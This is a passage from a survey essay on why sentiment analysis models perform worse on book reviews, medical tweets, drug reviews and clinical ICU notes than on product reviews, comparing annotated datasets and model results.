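Film reviews show that the mechanism exists. Comparing book reviews with reviews of another product on the same website, annotated by the same rules, helps show how much it matters for books. Luo and colleagues, who collected the reviews used in the ChatGPT test, drew 986 book reviews and 928 clothing reviews at random from one Amazon collection. Annotators marked each aspect that a reviewer gave an opinion on as positive, negative or mixed. The researchers then fine-tuned BART, a model that reads a text and generates another, on these reviews and four other domains together.

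| | Books | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (words and punctuation marks) | 109.1 | 44.1 |
| Marked aspects per review | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Positive / negative / mixed (%) | 66 / 22 / 12 | 66 / 19 / 14 |
| Annotator agreement (kappa) | 62.94 | 70.25 |
| BART, sentiment of given aspects (accuracy, %) | 73.85 | 83.55 |
| BART, finding aspects (F1) | 45.63 | 53.94 |
| BART, aspects and sentiment together (F1) | 31.90 | 43.14 |

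BART was ten points less accurate on books than on clothing, even when the researchers supplied the aspects. The test set had roughly 500 book aspects, so this is much firmer evidence than the 30 sentences in the ChatGPT test. Accuracy was even lower on business news, at 69.94%.

Label shift cannot be the cause, because the proportions of positive, negative and mixed labels are almost the same in both domains. Unfamiliar vocabulary does not explain much of it either, because books remained harder than clothing when the researchers trained BART on each domain alone. Its combined score was 34.76 on books and 49.40 on clothing. Leaving the tested domain out of the six training domains also lowered the score no more on books (14 points) than on clothing (18 points).

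Book reviews are difficult partly because people disagree about how to label them. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, with 100 as perfect agreement. Books had the lowest kappa of the six domains, just below restaurants at 63.88. The researchers also measured agreement on whole phrases with an F1 score. On that measure, books were only 1.5 points below clothing (59.06 against 60.51), and restaurants were lowest. The annotators disagreed more about books, but how much more depends on the measure.

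The lengths in the table fit the idea that book reviews contain a lot of text that expresses no opinion. Dividing length by the number of marked aspects gives 44 words per aspect for books, 26 for clothing, 23 for restaurants and 17 for hotels. The extra text could be plot description, but it could also be background about the author or details of the reader's own life.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2023) later annotated what appear to be the same reviews sentence by sentence in *MEMD-ABSA*, recording the aspect, its category, the opinion words and the sentiment. The averages given by Luo and colleagues imply that the 986 book reviews contain about 7,500 sentences. *MEMD-ABSA* has 2,967 book sentences, or 40% of that total, compared with 56% for clothing and 65% for hotels. If the missing sentences are those in which annotators found no opinion, about three in five sentences of a book review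 do not judge the book. The annotation steps make this explanation likely, but Cai and colleagues do not state it, and they may have dropped some sentences for other reasons.

In the same dataset, book reviewers imply their verdicts, as in "I missed my stop twice", about as often as laptop reviewers do. Cai and colleagues counted opinions with and without an opinion word, and with and without a named aspect, and found nearly the same proportions in all five of their domains. In each domain, about 60% of opinions had both a named aspect and an opinion word, and about 7% had neither. Implied verdicts still cause errors, and they could be harder to interpret in book reviews. A remark that an app takes seconds to respond is easy to recognize as a complaint, but a reader has to infer that someone missed a bus stop because the book was absorbing.

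Luo and colleagues told their annotators to look up any idiom they were unsure about. Their example was a laptop with performance "in the middle of the pack", which should receive no label. Neither team counted idioms by domain, so no figures support the claim that unusual expressions lower the scores on books.

Models trained on the sentence-level data narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the aspects were given, the best accuracy was 88.33% on books and 93.83% on clothing, both from a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. That model's macro F1 was almost equal in the two domains (61.77 and 62.00), but this score is unstable because fewer than 3% of labels in either domain are neutral. The gap was larger for finding the aspects, where the best F1 was 72.52 on books and 83.53 on clothing.

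Cai and colleagues also trained a model on four domains and tested it on the fifth. The task was to extract the aspect, the opinion words and the sentiment together. Compared with training on the domain itself, the score fell from 58.68 to 51.78 on books and from 73.56 to 60.39 on clothing. The drop was again larger on clothing, but books scored lower in both settings.

### What is an aspect of a book?

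Books are also hard to divide into aspects. Hamdan, Bellot and Bechet (2016), in *Sentiment Analysis in Scholarly Book Reviews*, point out that everyone accepts food and service as aspects of a restaurant, but books have no such obvious list. They asked the editors of a French academic platform to write one, and the editors came up with seven aspects, including the author's arguments, the scientific method and the organisation of the book.

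Three annotators marked French reviews of books in the social sciences and humanities. Two of them each marked roughly 3,000 opinion targets but agreed on only 1,294, and they gave the same sentiment to 1,077 of those. Most of their disagreements were about what the reviewer was judging. Some were trivial, such as marking "man" instead of "the man", which also counts as a disagreement under exact matching.

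A simple classifier that was given the target reached 79.4% accuracy on the French reviews of scholarly books, compared with 75.5% on English restaurant reviews and 77.87% on laptop reviews. The lead of a few points means little, because the languages and annotators differed and the researchers tuned a setting for the book reviews on the same data. But scholarly books rarely have a plot, so the result is what one would expect if storytelling, more than the subject of books, caused the errors.

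Many ordinary book reviews don't describe a plot either. Shapira and Pinter (2025), in *Information Types in Product Reviews*, used a language model to sort the sentences of Amazon reviews into 24 types, such as opinion, tip and product description. Book reviews gave tips or described situations in which the book would be useful more often than reviews of other products did. One reviewer, for example, recommended combining a book with other study methods to help a child. Shapira and Pinter suspect this pattern comes from self-help and other non-fiction. Luo and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both treated books as a single domain, which mixes study guides with novels. Scoring fiction and non-fiction separately would directly test the plot explanation.

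### Emotion, taste and star ratings

Reviews of other products suggest that emotional writing is not what these errors have in common. Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig (2026), in *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness*, gave GPT-4 the text of 28,900 product reviews and asked it to guess the number of stars. Its guess was wrong for 37% of the reviews, but off by two or more stars for only about 5%. The researchers expected larger errors on hedonic goods, which people buy for pleasure, than on utilitarian goods, which they buy to get something done. Mascara and smartphones counted as hedonic, printers and vacuum cleaners as utilitarian.

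GPT-4's errors were smaller on the hedonic goods by 0.058 of a star, after allowing for the rating and the length and age of the review. The difference is tiny, though statistically significant in such a large sample. Winter and colleagues suggest that people who buy for pleasure state their opinions more openly, with words such as "great!". Their follow-up measurement of subjectivity does not settle the matter, because the coefficient they report is negative and their explanation seems to need a positive one. Either way, strong feeling did not confuse GPT-4. The products they name do not include books, however, and nearly all the feeling in a mascara review is about the mascara. A review of a novel may also describe the characters' feelings, so the difficulty there is more likely to be working out what the feeling is about.

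Some of the error also comes from the reviews themselves. Winter and colleagues showed 1,063 people one review each, without its rating, and asked them to guess the stars. For each additional star of error in GPT-4's guess, people's error was about 0.39 stars larger on average. Reviewers don't always write down everything behind their rating, so neither people nor models can recover it every time from the text alone.

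Readers differ widely in how they judge books. *Are some books better than others?* (2025) examines how far ratings on the book site Goodreads depend on the reader rather than the book. The researchers worried that people could rate books they had not read, which would exaggerate the reader's influence, so they repeated their analysis on 58,199 written reviews. They used a small language model to label each review positive or negative. If the model tended to label reviews negative because the plot was sad, those errors would affect the results.

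Predicting a rating from a reader's taste is a different task from identifying the sentiment of a review, though the two are easily confused. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each of 1,000 Amazon readers, a model received a description of a book and five of the reader's past reviews with their ratings. It had to predict the reader's rating of the book without seeing their review of it.

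On films, o3 had smaller errors than either of two traditional methods. On books, the models did worse than simply predicting the reader's average rating. Ryu and Yanaka point out that the book ratings are heavily skewed towards the maximum, so always guessing high is a strong strategy. This result concerns the proportions of ratings and readers' taste, and it isn't evidence that the models misread book reviews, because the prompt never included the review whose rating they were predicting.

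### Does the gap persist?

The performance gap between book and product reviews has mostly closed for whole reviews, since fine-tuned BERT already did about as well on Amazon book reviews as on electronics. A whole review usually contains at least one plain verdict, often near the end, and a classifier can use the rest of the text to make up for a misread plot sentence.

For single sentences and single aspects, the gap was still about five points for the best trained models of 2023. A direct test today would run a current model on the book and clothing sentences of Cai and colleagues, with a trained baseline for each domain. The recent studies that involve books or fiction measure other things. For example, Daruwalla, Mayande and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Analysis of Sentiment Predictions using Syntactic & Semantic Context Assessment Summarization*, ran Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on Goodreads,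 Amazon and Google business reviews to see whether it gives the same answer twice. Several of them work for Tellagence, the company that developed the method they were testing. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, for instance by always reading a tragic plot as a sign of a bad book. Training data for books is still scarce. The mix in *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) has only 286 book reviews, beside 19,503 synthetic examples from 46 domains.

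Tests on fiction come closest to showing how plot description affects sentiment scores, because a novel contains plot but no reviewer's opinion. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) compares automatic scores with human ratings on 8,870 English sentences from several genres. VADER, a tool based on a word list, correlated with the human ratings at 0.47 on letters and 0.37 on fiction. One of the neural models did better on both, at 0.69 and 0.57, but its drop was about as large. The human raters agreed with each other slightly more on fiction than on letters, so unreliable labels do not explain the drop.

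The most recent test, in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (Suslov and Hashimoto, 2026), compared Google's 2026 open model Gemma 4 31B with two human raters on 1,923 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The model and the raters scored each sentence from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Gemma's ranking agreed with the human ranking fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.604, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Two older classifiers built for tweets reached about 0.50.

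Gemma's actual scores were less convincing. The raters placed 84% of the sentences near the middle of the scale, and a program that answered 5 every time was off by 0.597 points on average, compared with 0.822 for Gemma. On the 305 sentences that the raters found clearly positive or negative, Gemma did better, with an average error of 1.116 compared with 1.962 for the constant answer. A much smaller BERT model had an average error of only 0.726 on those sentences, although Suslov and Hashimoto had trained it only on labels that Gemma had given to sentences from other books. That could happen if Gemma's scores are often too extreme and training on thousands of them evens out the excess.

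Suslov and Hashimoto also noticed that Gemma tended to rate sentences about violence, death or crime too negatively, even when the story around them was positive. They give no count of these errors, and they tested only one novel and one medium-sized model, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better. But Turney described the same error in 2002, and Gemma makes it despite having been trained on far more fiction than his program looked up. This is good reason to expect that models of this size still score lower on sentences from reviews of novels than on sentences about clothes, though probably by less than ChatGPT did in 2023.

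## Medical posts and drug reviews: rare terms and unclear targets

ChatGPT's other weak domain in the 2023 test was medicine. The medical text in that test consisted only of the METS-CoV tweets about COVID-19, not hospital notes. Despite its title, *A Sentiment Analysis of Medical Text Based on Deep Learning* (2024) uses the same tweets in its experiments.

### What the medicine domain contained

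Zhou and colleagues downloaded tweets posted between February 2020 and September 2021. Removing retweets and non-English tweets left about 369 million. They then dropped tweets with links, which often repeat someone else's message, and kept those containing a word from a list of symptoms. They drew 6,000 at random from the remaining 2.2 million, then added 4,000 that a model had picked out as rich in drug and vaccine names.

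The annotators came from medicine, public health and pharmaceutical science. They marked seven types of name: people, places, organisations, diseases, symptoms, drugs and vaccines. They judged sentiment only towards people, organisations, drugs and vaccines. In the released files, Zhou and colleagues give a disease such as "sleep apnea" the sentiment "null". The final set has 9,101 sentiment targets in 5,278 tweets.

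| Target | Number | Positive (%) | Neutral (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,212 | 12 | 56 | 32 |
| Organisations | 2,711 | 7 | 69 | 24 |
| Drugs | 1,566 | 24 | 65 | 10 |
| Vaccines | 1,612 | 10 | 79 | 12 |
| All | 9,101 | 12 | 65 | 22 |

Although this domain is labelled medical, almost two thirds of its targets are people and organisations. Almost two thirds of the labels are neutral, compared with fewer than 3% in the book and clothing sentences that Cai and colleagues annotated. Targets in product reviews usually attract an opinion, but a model that labels every target as positive or negative will make many mistakes on these tweets.

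Even specialists found the labels difficult. After six practice rounds, the annotators worked in pairs, and a third person settled disagreements. Their agreement on sentiment was 78.4%. ChatGPT's accuracy was similar when it was given the targets, at about 77% on 30 examples.

### Unfamiliar drug names

Wang and colleagues attributed the weak result to the rarity of medical text. Rare words could cause errors in two ways. A language model splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a rare drug name becomes several pieces that seldom appeared together in training, so the model may not identify the name as a drug. It may also identify the drug but miss what the sentence implies. For example, the invented tweet "Day 4 of HCQ, sats back to 97" contains no opinion word, and a reader has to know that HCQ is the drug hydroxychloroquine and that 97% is a healthy blood oxygen level.

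METS-CoV allows a test of each problem. For name recognition, Zhou and colleagues compared general models with COVID-Twitter-BERT, a version of the larger BERT further pre-trained on 97 million tweets about the pandemic. They trained all the models on the same 7,000 annotated tweets. The extra pre-training raised the larger BERT's F1 score by 5.1 points for organisations and 3.8 for people, but by only 0.8 for drugs, from 85.5 to 86.4. RoBERTa-large, a general model, scored slightly higher on drugs, at 86.8. Drug names were also easier to find than names of organisations or diseases. The annotated tweets will have taught the models some drug names, however, so these results are weaker evidence about models without that training.

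*Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) describes a language-model pipeline that finds drug names and medical conditions in Reddit posts and WebMD reviews. Its best F1 score against physicians' annotations was 0.969 for medications and 0.973 for conditions. Scores this high mean that rare names could have caused only a few errors in this data, although psychiatric drugs are an easier case than newly released drugs.

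Judging the sentiment towards a drug was harder. The table gives accuracy on the METS-CoV test set for the same model design with and without the pandemic tweets. The first column gives the accuracy of always answering "neutral", calculated from the label counts.

| Accuracy (%) on | Always "neutral" | BERT | COVID-Twitter-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.3 | 64.4 | 73.7 |
| Organisations | 65.9 | 73.3 | 78.5 |
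| Drugs | 62.6 | 62.4 | 75.1 |
| Vaccines | 77.2 | 77.2 | 79.2 |
| All | 61.3 | 68.87 | 76.29 |

Ordinary BERT was no more accurate on drugs and vaccines than always answering "neutral". Its macro F1 on drugs was 49, against 26 for always answering "neutral", so it did detect some opinions, but its false alarms offset the gain in accuracy. A second design, which also uses the grammatical links between words, gained even more on drugs from the pandemic tweets, with accuracy rising from 63.61% to 76.92%.

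The extra pre-training added about 13 points to judging opinions of drugs but less than one point to finding their names. Presumably the model learned more about how people argued about these drugs than about rare terms. The ordinary BERT in the table is the smaller version, so model size may explain some of the sentiment gain, but probably only a little, since moving from the smaller to the larger BERT added only half a point to name recognition overall.

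Most of the remaining errors lay between neutral and one of the polarities. The best model seldom confused praise with complaint.

### Which names count as targets

ChatGPT did far worse when it had to find the targets itself, scoring below 10 even after human correction. It was prompted for the aspects in a review, whereas the METS-CoV annotators had marked four types of names, even if no one expressed an opinion about them.

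Two example tweets from Zhou and colleagues show how much these instructions differ. In one, the writer asks whether Governor Cuomo has banned a promising malaria drug for New Yorkers with COVID-19. The annotators marked the governor and the drug. Someone looking for aspects in a review might answer "ban, negative" or find no aspect. In the other, the writer refuses the vaccine because of a weak immune system and wants to take only Ocrevus, a multiple sclerosis drug. The annotators marked the vaccine and Ocrevus but not "side effects", which a reader of reviews would probably list first.

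The claim that this mismatch caused the low score is an inference from the guidelines. Wang and colleagues write only that extraction remains a challenge in a rare domain like medicine. We can use the label counts to compare the explanations by calculating F1 for a model that makes one kind of error and is otherwise perfect. For example, a model that misses every drug and vaccine but finds every person and organisation returns 5,923 correct pairs out of 9,101, so F1 = 2 × 5,923 / (5,923 + 9,101) = 0.79. The other rows are calculated the same way.

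| Hypothetical model, otherwise perfect | Extraction F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Misses every drug and vaccine | 79 |
| Returns every disease, symptom and place as well | at least 65 |
| Skips every neutral target | 51 |
| Skips every neutral target and misses every drug and vaccine | 40 |

Unfamiliar drug names alone could lower the score by at most 21 points, because most targets are not drugs or vaccines. Skipping neutral targets, which a request for opinions encourages, would lower it by 49. But ChatGPT scored far below even the last row. The extra symptoms and diseases should not have lowered its human-corrected score either, because the reviewers deleted reasonable extras. So ChatGPT must have made other errors too, perhaps by returning events and actions such as the ban instead of the names. Thirty tweets would contain about 52 targets at the collection's average rate, and ChatGPT's corrected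 score corresponds to only four correct pairs.

Models trained on product reviews failed in the same way on tweets unrelated to medicine, where medical vocabulary can't explain the low scores. BERT trained only on restaurant reviews scored 3.27 on the COVID-19 tweets and 1.67 on general tweets. Trained only on laptop reviews, it scored 5.14 and 3.43. Both models had learned that a target is a feature of a product, but the targets in the general tweets are mostly names of celebrities, companies and products.

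However, BERT trained on the nine other datasets, including financial headlines and tweets with names as targets, did almost as badly on the COVID-19 tweets as ChatGPT, so its training on names did not carry over to METS-CoV. It did much better on general tweets when those were left out of training. Wang and colleagues trained on the nine datasets one after another, so the model may have retained mainly what it learned from the last few. The METS-CoV scheme, in which many tweets have several targets and most targets are neutral, may also be unusual enough that a model has to see examples of it.

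Patients' reviews of their care also provide evidence that instructions matter. In *Identifying healthcare needs with patient experience reviews using ChatGPT*, researchers gave ChatGPT templates that listed the aspects of care to look for and asked it to reason in steps. It reached an F1 of 0.912, much higher than when they described the same task directly. The reviews contained the same medical words under both prompts, so the gain came from the instructions. The effect of the templates can't be separated from that of the step-by-step reasoning.

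### Symptoms in a favourable review

Even an enthusiastic drug review usually describes an illness, because that is why the patient took the drug. "My migraine is gone" names a painful condition but praises the drug. In *drug reviews*, a collection on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, one patient calls a birth-control pill a "lifesaver" for controlling her bipolar disorder. The "horrible mood swings" she mentions occur when she stops taking it, so they are a reason to recommend the pill.

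A phrase that sounds neutral can also express a complaint. Another patient in the collection took gabapentin for hot flashes, reported "absolutely no change except for weight gain", and gave the drug one star. "No change" would be neutral about most products and good news about a tumour, but here it means that the drug failed.

Symptom descriptions pose a problem similar to that of plot descriptions, but symptoms are the main evidence of whether a drug works, whereas a sad plot is little evidence of whether a novel is good. A filter that deleted all sentences about symptoms, as Pang and Lee deleted plot sentences from film reviews, would discard the reasons for the verdict. The model has to work out whether the symptom occurred before, during or after use of the drug.

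Tools that add up the tone of words cannot separate a reviewer's description of an illness from their opinion of the drug. *Sentiment Analysis of Online Reviews for Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors* (Compagner, Lester and Dorsch, 2021) applied such a tool to reviews of antidepressants. The average sentiment was 0.065 for one class of drugs and 0.005 for the other, where zero is neutral. Yet in the larger collection that supplied these reviews, two thirds of all reviews gave at least seven stars out of ten. The figures are not strictly comparable, because antidepressants may be less popular than other drugs, but we would expect a near-zero average if descriptions of depression cancelled out the praise. Highly rated reviews still had a higher average, so the tool did detect some of the reviewers' opinion of the drugs.

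### Reviews of drugs

Drug reviews are the closest medical counterpart of product reviews because customers write them and give star ratings. Gräßer, Kallumadi and colleagues (2018), in *Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis of Drug Reviews Applying Cross-Domain and Cross-Data Learning*, collected 215,063 reviews from Drugs.com and 3,551 from Druglib.com. They counted four stars or fewer as negative, five or six as neutral, and seven or more as positive. In the Drugs.com set, 66% of reviews were positive, 25% negative and 9% neutral.

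Researchers trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each word or short phrase. It reached 92.24% accuracy when trained and tested on Drugs.com reviews. They then trained it on reviews for one condition and tested it on reviews for another.

| Accuracy (%) on reviews for | Trained on contraception | Trained on depression | Trained on pain | Trained on anxiety | Trained on type 2 diabetes |
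|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | 95.57 | 64.40 | 59.36 | 60.59 | 62.12 |
| Depression | 62.05 | 90.13 | 75.21 | 77.07 | 66.98 |
| Pain | 66.53 | 78.80 | 92.65 | 80.72 | 57.70 |
| Anxiety | 64.35 | 82.64 | 79.74 | 92.37 | 67.51 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 69.90 | 71.83 | 68.17 | 69.48 | 94.74 |

Average accuracy was 93% within a condition and 69% across conditions. This 24-point drop is more than twice the drop between Amazon product categories before adaptation, even though all the texts here are drug reviews from one website. Classifiers transferred better between related conditions. The depression and anxiety reviews cover 115 and 81 drugs, with 33 in common, and a classifier trained on depression reviews got 82.64% of the anxiety reviews right. Contraception and anxiety share no drugs, and accuracy for that pair was only 64.35%.

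Unfamiliar words explain part of the loss. Reviews of contraceptives, for example, rarely mention panic attacks. Changes of meaning may add to the loss, since "I've lost eight pounds" would usually be praise in a review of a diabetes drug but could be a complaint in a review of an antidepressant. Mansour and colleagues measured how often words change polarity in this way for Amazon products, but Gräßer and colleagues did not do so for drug reviews.

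The true loss may be smaller than 24 points, because duplicate reviews may have inflated the within-condition scores. Those scores look very high for such a simple classifier, given that neutral reviews were the main source of error. If a site lists the same review under a drug's brand name and its generic name, copies can end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can score well by memorizing them. Gräßer and colleagues do not mention checking for copies.

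Their results across websites were less extreme. The classifier trained on Drugs.com got 75.29% of the Druglib reviews right, about the same as one trained on Druglib itself (75.19%). Having 50 times as many training reviews apparently made up for the change of site. The classifier trained on the small Druglib set got 70.06% right on Drugs.com, only four points better than calling every review positive.

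Predictions about side effects transferred worst. Druglib has a separate field for side effects, with a severity rating, so the researchers trained on that field and tested on 400 Drugs.com reviews that two people had labelled by hand. Accuracy fell from 76.93% on Druglib to 49.75% on Drugs.com. The model labelled many reviews with no side effects or severe ones as "mild or moderate". Label shift would also produce this error, because 53% of the Druglib labels were mild or moderate and 17% were severe, compared with 28% and 40% in the Drugs.com sample. The text differed as well, since Drugs.com reviews mix side effects with benefits and other topics, so the test cannot separate the two causes.

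### Language models on patients' posts

Recent language models have been much better at reading symptoms in context. The closest tests use forum posts and comments about treatment, which have no star ratings. Cummins and Yu (2026), in *Identifying Patient Sentiment in Atopic Dermatitis Treatment*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on Reddit comments about four eczema drugs. They used the 84 comments, out of 100, that two dermatologists had labelled the same way. GPT-4o got 82% right, compared with 56% for DistilBERT, a small model trained on film reviews, and 38% for VADER, the word-list tool.

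*The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (Li, Karampatakis and colleagues, 2025) used 400 posts from two British online communities, one for people with asthma and one for people with lung disease. Five experts labelled the posts with a codebook, a written guide to the labels and borderline cases, and the researchers put the same rules into the prompts. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 81% and 89%, compared with 48% to 72% for older tools.

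The older tools in that test included BioBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on biomedical text, which Li and colleagues then trained on tweets. For each expert label, the table shows the percentage of posts with that label that a model labelled correctly.

| Texts and model | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema comments, GPT-4o | 92 | 68 | 100 |
| Eczema comments, DistilBERT | 58 | 51 | 65 |
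| Eczema comments, VADER | 62 | 32 | 18 |
| Asthma posts, o3 with examples | 97 | 63 | 85 |
| Asthma posts, BioBERT (balanced tweets) | 51 | 54 | 85 |
| Lung disease posts, o3 with examples | 92 | 53 | 91 |
| Lung disease posts, BioBERT (balanced tweets) | 71 | 67 | 85 |

BioBERT's training included far more medical vocabulary than a general BERT's, yet it missed half of the positive asthma posts. The published scores imply that it labelled about 94 posts negative, while the experts labelled only 54 negative. It may have mistaken mentions of breathlessness and hospital visits for complaints. Its training may have encouraged this error, because a word-based program had labelled many of the training tweets.

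VADER made the opposite mistake on the eczema comments and found only 3 of the 17 negative ones. One patient had hoped that the drug Dupixent "would provide relief too" but was still itchy. A word list counts "relief" as positive even when the patient never got any. Word-based tools therefore make errors in both directions on medical posts, as Turney's program did on plot descriptions.

GPT-4o found all 17 negative comments and 24 of the 26 positive ones, so symptom words seem to have caused it little trouble. The sample is small, and Cummins and Yu point out that dropping the comments the dermatologists disagreed on probably raised the score. Li and colleagues kept the difficult posts and still found that the models agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Both teams tested models on whole posts or the overall view of a drug, and neither asked a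 model to find the targets itself.

Newer models also classify pandemic tweets better. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* sorted Canadian tweets by whether the writer supported or opposed public health measures such as masks and vaccination. Its statistical method allowed for errors in both the human labels and the models' answers. A large language model detected more than 60% of the tweets in every class, while an older neural network detected fewer than half of the supporting tweets and fewer than half of the opposing ones.

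The neutral class remains difficult, as it was for the trained models on METS-CoV. Of GPT-4o's 15 errors on the eczema comments, 13 were neutral comments that it labelled positive or negative. The neutral eczema comments were mostly requests for information, such as how to get a drug or join a trial. In the asthma and lung disease posts, o3 missed between a third and a half of the neutral ones, though there were only 41 and 30 of these.

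These errors matter most when someone counts opinions. Cummins and Yu then ran GPT-4o on all 27,272 comments that named one of the four drugs, and reported that 29.8% of those about dupilumab were positive. In the labelled sample, GPT-4o had found opinions in at least 54 comments, while the dermatologists had found them in 43. Unless that sample was unusual, the full count overstates how many patients expressed an opinion about their treatment.

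## Clinical notes: what positive and negative mean there

People who post about a drug usually want to tell others whether it worked. A doctor in an intensive-care unit writes a note to record what has happened to the patient and what the staff should do next. Because the note isn't a review, "positive" and "negative" need another meaning.

In clinical notes, researchers usually tie "positive" and "negative" to the patient's health. Denecke and Reichenpfader (2023), in *Sentiment analysis of clinical narratives*, define a clinical sentiment as "a judgment, thought or attitude promoted by an observation" about a person's health. In most studies of hospital notes, sentiment means whether the writer expects the patient to get better or worse.

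Clinical notes are a clear case of concept shift. A model may mislabel a note even if every word in it appeared in the training data, because the label, unlike that of a product review, does not depend on whether the writer is pleased.

### Phrases that change their meaning

Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, give two examples from intensive care. "No further deterioration" is reassuring, but a tool built for reviews may score it as negative because of the word "deterioration". "Patient comfortable" may mean that the staff have stopped trying to cure the patient and now aim only to relieve suffering. The table lists other phrases from hospital notes.

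| Phrase | Likely reading in a product review | Meaning in a clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| "No further deterioration" | Faint praise for a worn product | The patient has stopped getting worse |
| "Comfortable" | Praise for shoes or a chair | The patient is recovering well, or is dying without pain |
| "Extubated" | None | Staff have removed the breathing tube, usually because the patient can breathe alone |
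| "Stable frontal infarct" | "Stable" is praise | An area of dead brain tissue has not changed |
| "Requiring ventilatory support" | "Support" is praise | The patient needs a machine to breathe |

"Requiring ventilatory support" is clear to anyone who knows what a ventilator does, so a model that has read enough medical text should interpret it correctly. "Comfortable" is ambiguous even to a doctor who sees only that sentence. The rest of the note usually makes the meaning clear, for example by mentioning a plan to move the patient to an ordinary ward or a meeting with the family about stopping treatment. "Extubated" is also ambiguous, since staff also remove the tube when they withdraw life support. A model that receives single sentences, as ChatGPT did in the 2023 test, would lack the context to tell which meaning applies.

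### Review tools on hospital notes

*Construct validity of six sentiment analysis methods* (Weissman, Ungar and colleagues, 2019) applied six general sentiment tools to 793,725 notes from 41,283 hospital stays that included intensive care. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Five of the tools look words up in a list. The sixth, CoreNLP, uses a neural network trained on sentences from film reviews.

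One of the lists, Opinion, was made for customer reviews, so it shows directly what happens when product-review sentiment is applied to clinical text. Its second most frequent match in the notes was "patient", which appeared 588,213 times. The list labels the word positive, presumably because a patient person is pleasant. It also labels "right" positive, although doctors mostly use it for a side of the body, and "bs" negative. In the notes, "bs" stands for breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar, but Weissman and colleagues suspect that the list includes it as a swear word from electronics reviews. These three words account for 31% of all appearances of the list's ten most frequent matches, and none of them indicates the patient's outlook.

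The tools also disagreed with each other. CoreNLP found a median of 9% positive sentiment in a day's notes, while sentimentr found 71% in the same notes. The lists contained only 5.4% to 20.1% of the words in a typical stay's notes.

Even so, for four of the six tools, patients were less likely to die on days when their notes scored as more positive, after the researchers adjusted for age, illness severity and other factors. A tool can misread many individual words and still pick up the general tone when it averages over a whole day's notes. But adding the scores to a standard statistical model of first-day data did not meaningfully improve its predictions of death, and a more flexible model improved only slightly. For most of the tools, more positive notes were also associated with slightly more pain. Weissman and colleagues had no human labels to compare the scores with, so they couldn't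 measure how often each tool misjudged a note.

In *Distinguishing Clinical Sentiment* (Holderness, Cawkwell and colleagues, 2019), three clinicians labelled 5,150 sentences from psychiatric records by the writer's attitude to the patient's prognosis. They did this separately for seven areas that affect the risk of readmission, such as mood, work and substance use. Under this scheme, "Denies substance use or alcohol other than an occasional glass of wine" is positive, and "Casually dressed and wearing knit vest and belt" is neutral.

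The researchers trained a small neural network on 3,500 of the sentences and compared it with Pattern, a general word list that Weissman and colleagues had also tested. The table shows F1 on the remaining 1,650, averaged over the seven areas.

| F1 | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern word list | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Network trained on clinicians' labels | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

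Pattern found only 23% of the positive sentences and 25% of the negative ones, and labeled most of the rest neutral. Holderness and colleagues explain that words such as "hallucination" and "employed" are missing from its word list because they carry no sentiment elsewhere. So Pattern failed mostly because it lacked clinical words, whereas the Opinion list gave ordinary words the wrong sentiment. A missing word looks like covariate shift, but adding it to the list means deciding whether it is good or bad news, which depends on what "positive" means in clinical notes.

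The way the network was trained suggests that the labels were a bigger obstacle than the vocabulary, at least in psychiatry, where much of the vocabulary is ordinary English. The network learned clinical sentiment from a few thousand labels, using an encoder that Google had trained on general web text to turn each sentence into numbers. Holderness and colleagues had found earlier that this encoder worked better than others trained on smaller amounts of hospital text. However, the network did no better than the word list on neutral sentences, and its score on positive ones was still low.

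### Where the correlations come from

Martin-Loeches and Cai support the case for specialised tools with figures from *Negativity and Positivity in the ICU* (Kennedy, Chiu and colleagues, 2023). General sentiment classifiers correlated with clinicians' labels at 0.28 to 0.46, while tools designed for clinical text reached 0.62 to 0.84. The study is more limited than this comparison implies.

Kennedy and colleagues asked critical-care experts to agree on a list of 72 positive and 103 negative words and phrases. They then labelled 1,493 fragments of notes, each containing at least one listed term, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. A single annotator produced the labels used for training. As a check, three clinicians labelled 100 excerpts, and their agreement was good, at 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

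The keyword list's score is the number of negative keywords divided by all keywords found. It correlated with the labels at 0.74. DeBERTa-v3, a neural network the team trained on some of the fragments, reached 0.81 on others.

The choice of fragments favoured the keyword list, because every fragment contained at least one of its keywords. The list did much worse when another team applied it to whole notes. The study is good evidence that three older general tools, Stanza, sentimentr and Pattern, do badly on intensive-care notes, but it did not test any large language model.

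### Five clinicians and 300 notes

In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) produced the first public set of intensive-care notes with sentiment labels from clinicians. They sampled 300 notes from MIMIC-III, 156 by physicians and 144 by nurses, and asked two consultants and three registrars (doctors still training as specialists) to read each one in full.

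Annotators judged whether the note's writer believed that the patient's health was improving or would improve, was deteriorating, or was doing neither. They could also answer that they could not tell from the note. They marked the passages that had influenced their answers.

The work took 15 months. Nagoor and colleagues recruited 15 clinicians, but ten dropped out because they struggled to find time for the compulsory data-access training and the reading. The 300 notes were meant to be a pilot but became the whole dataset.

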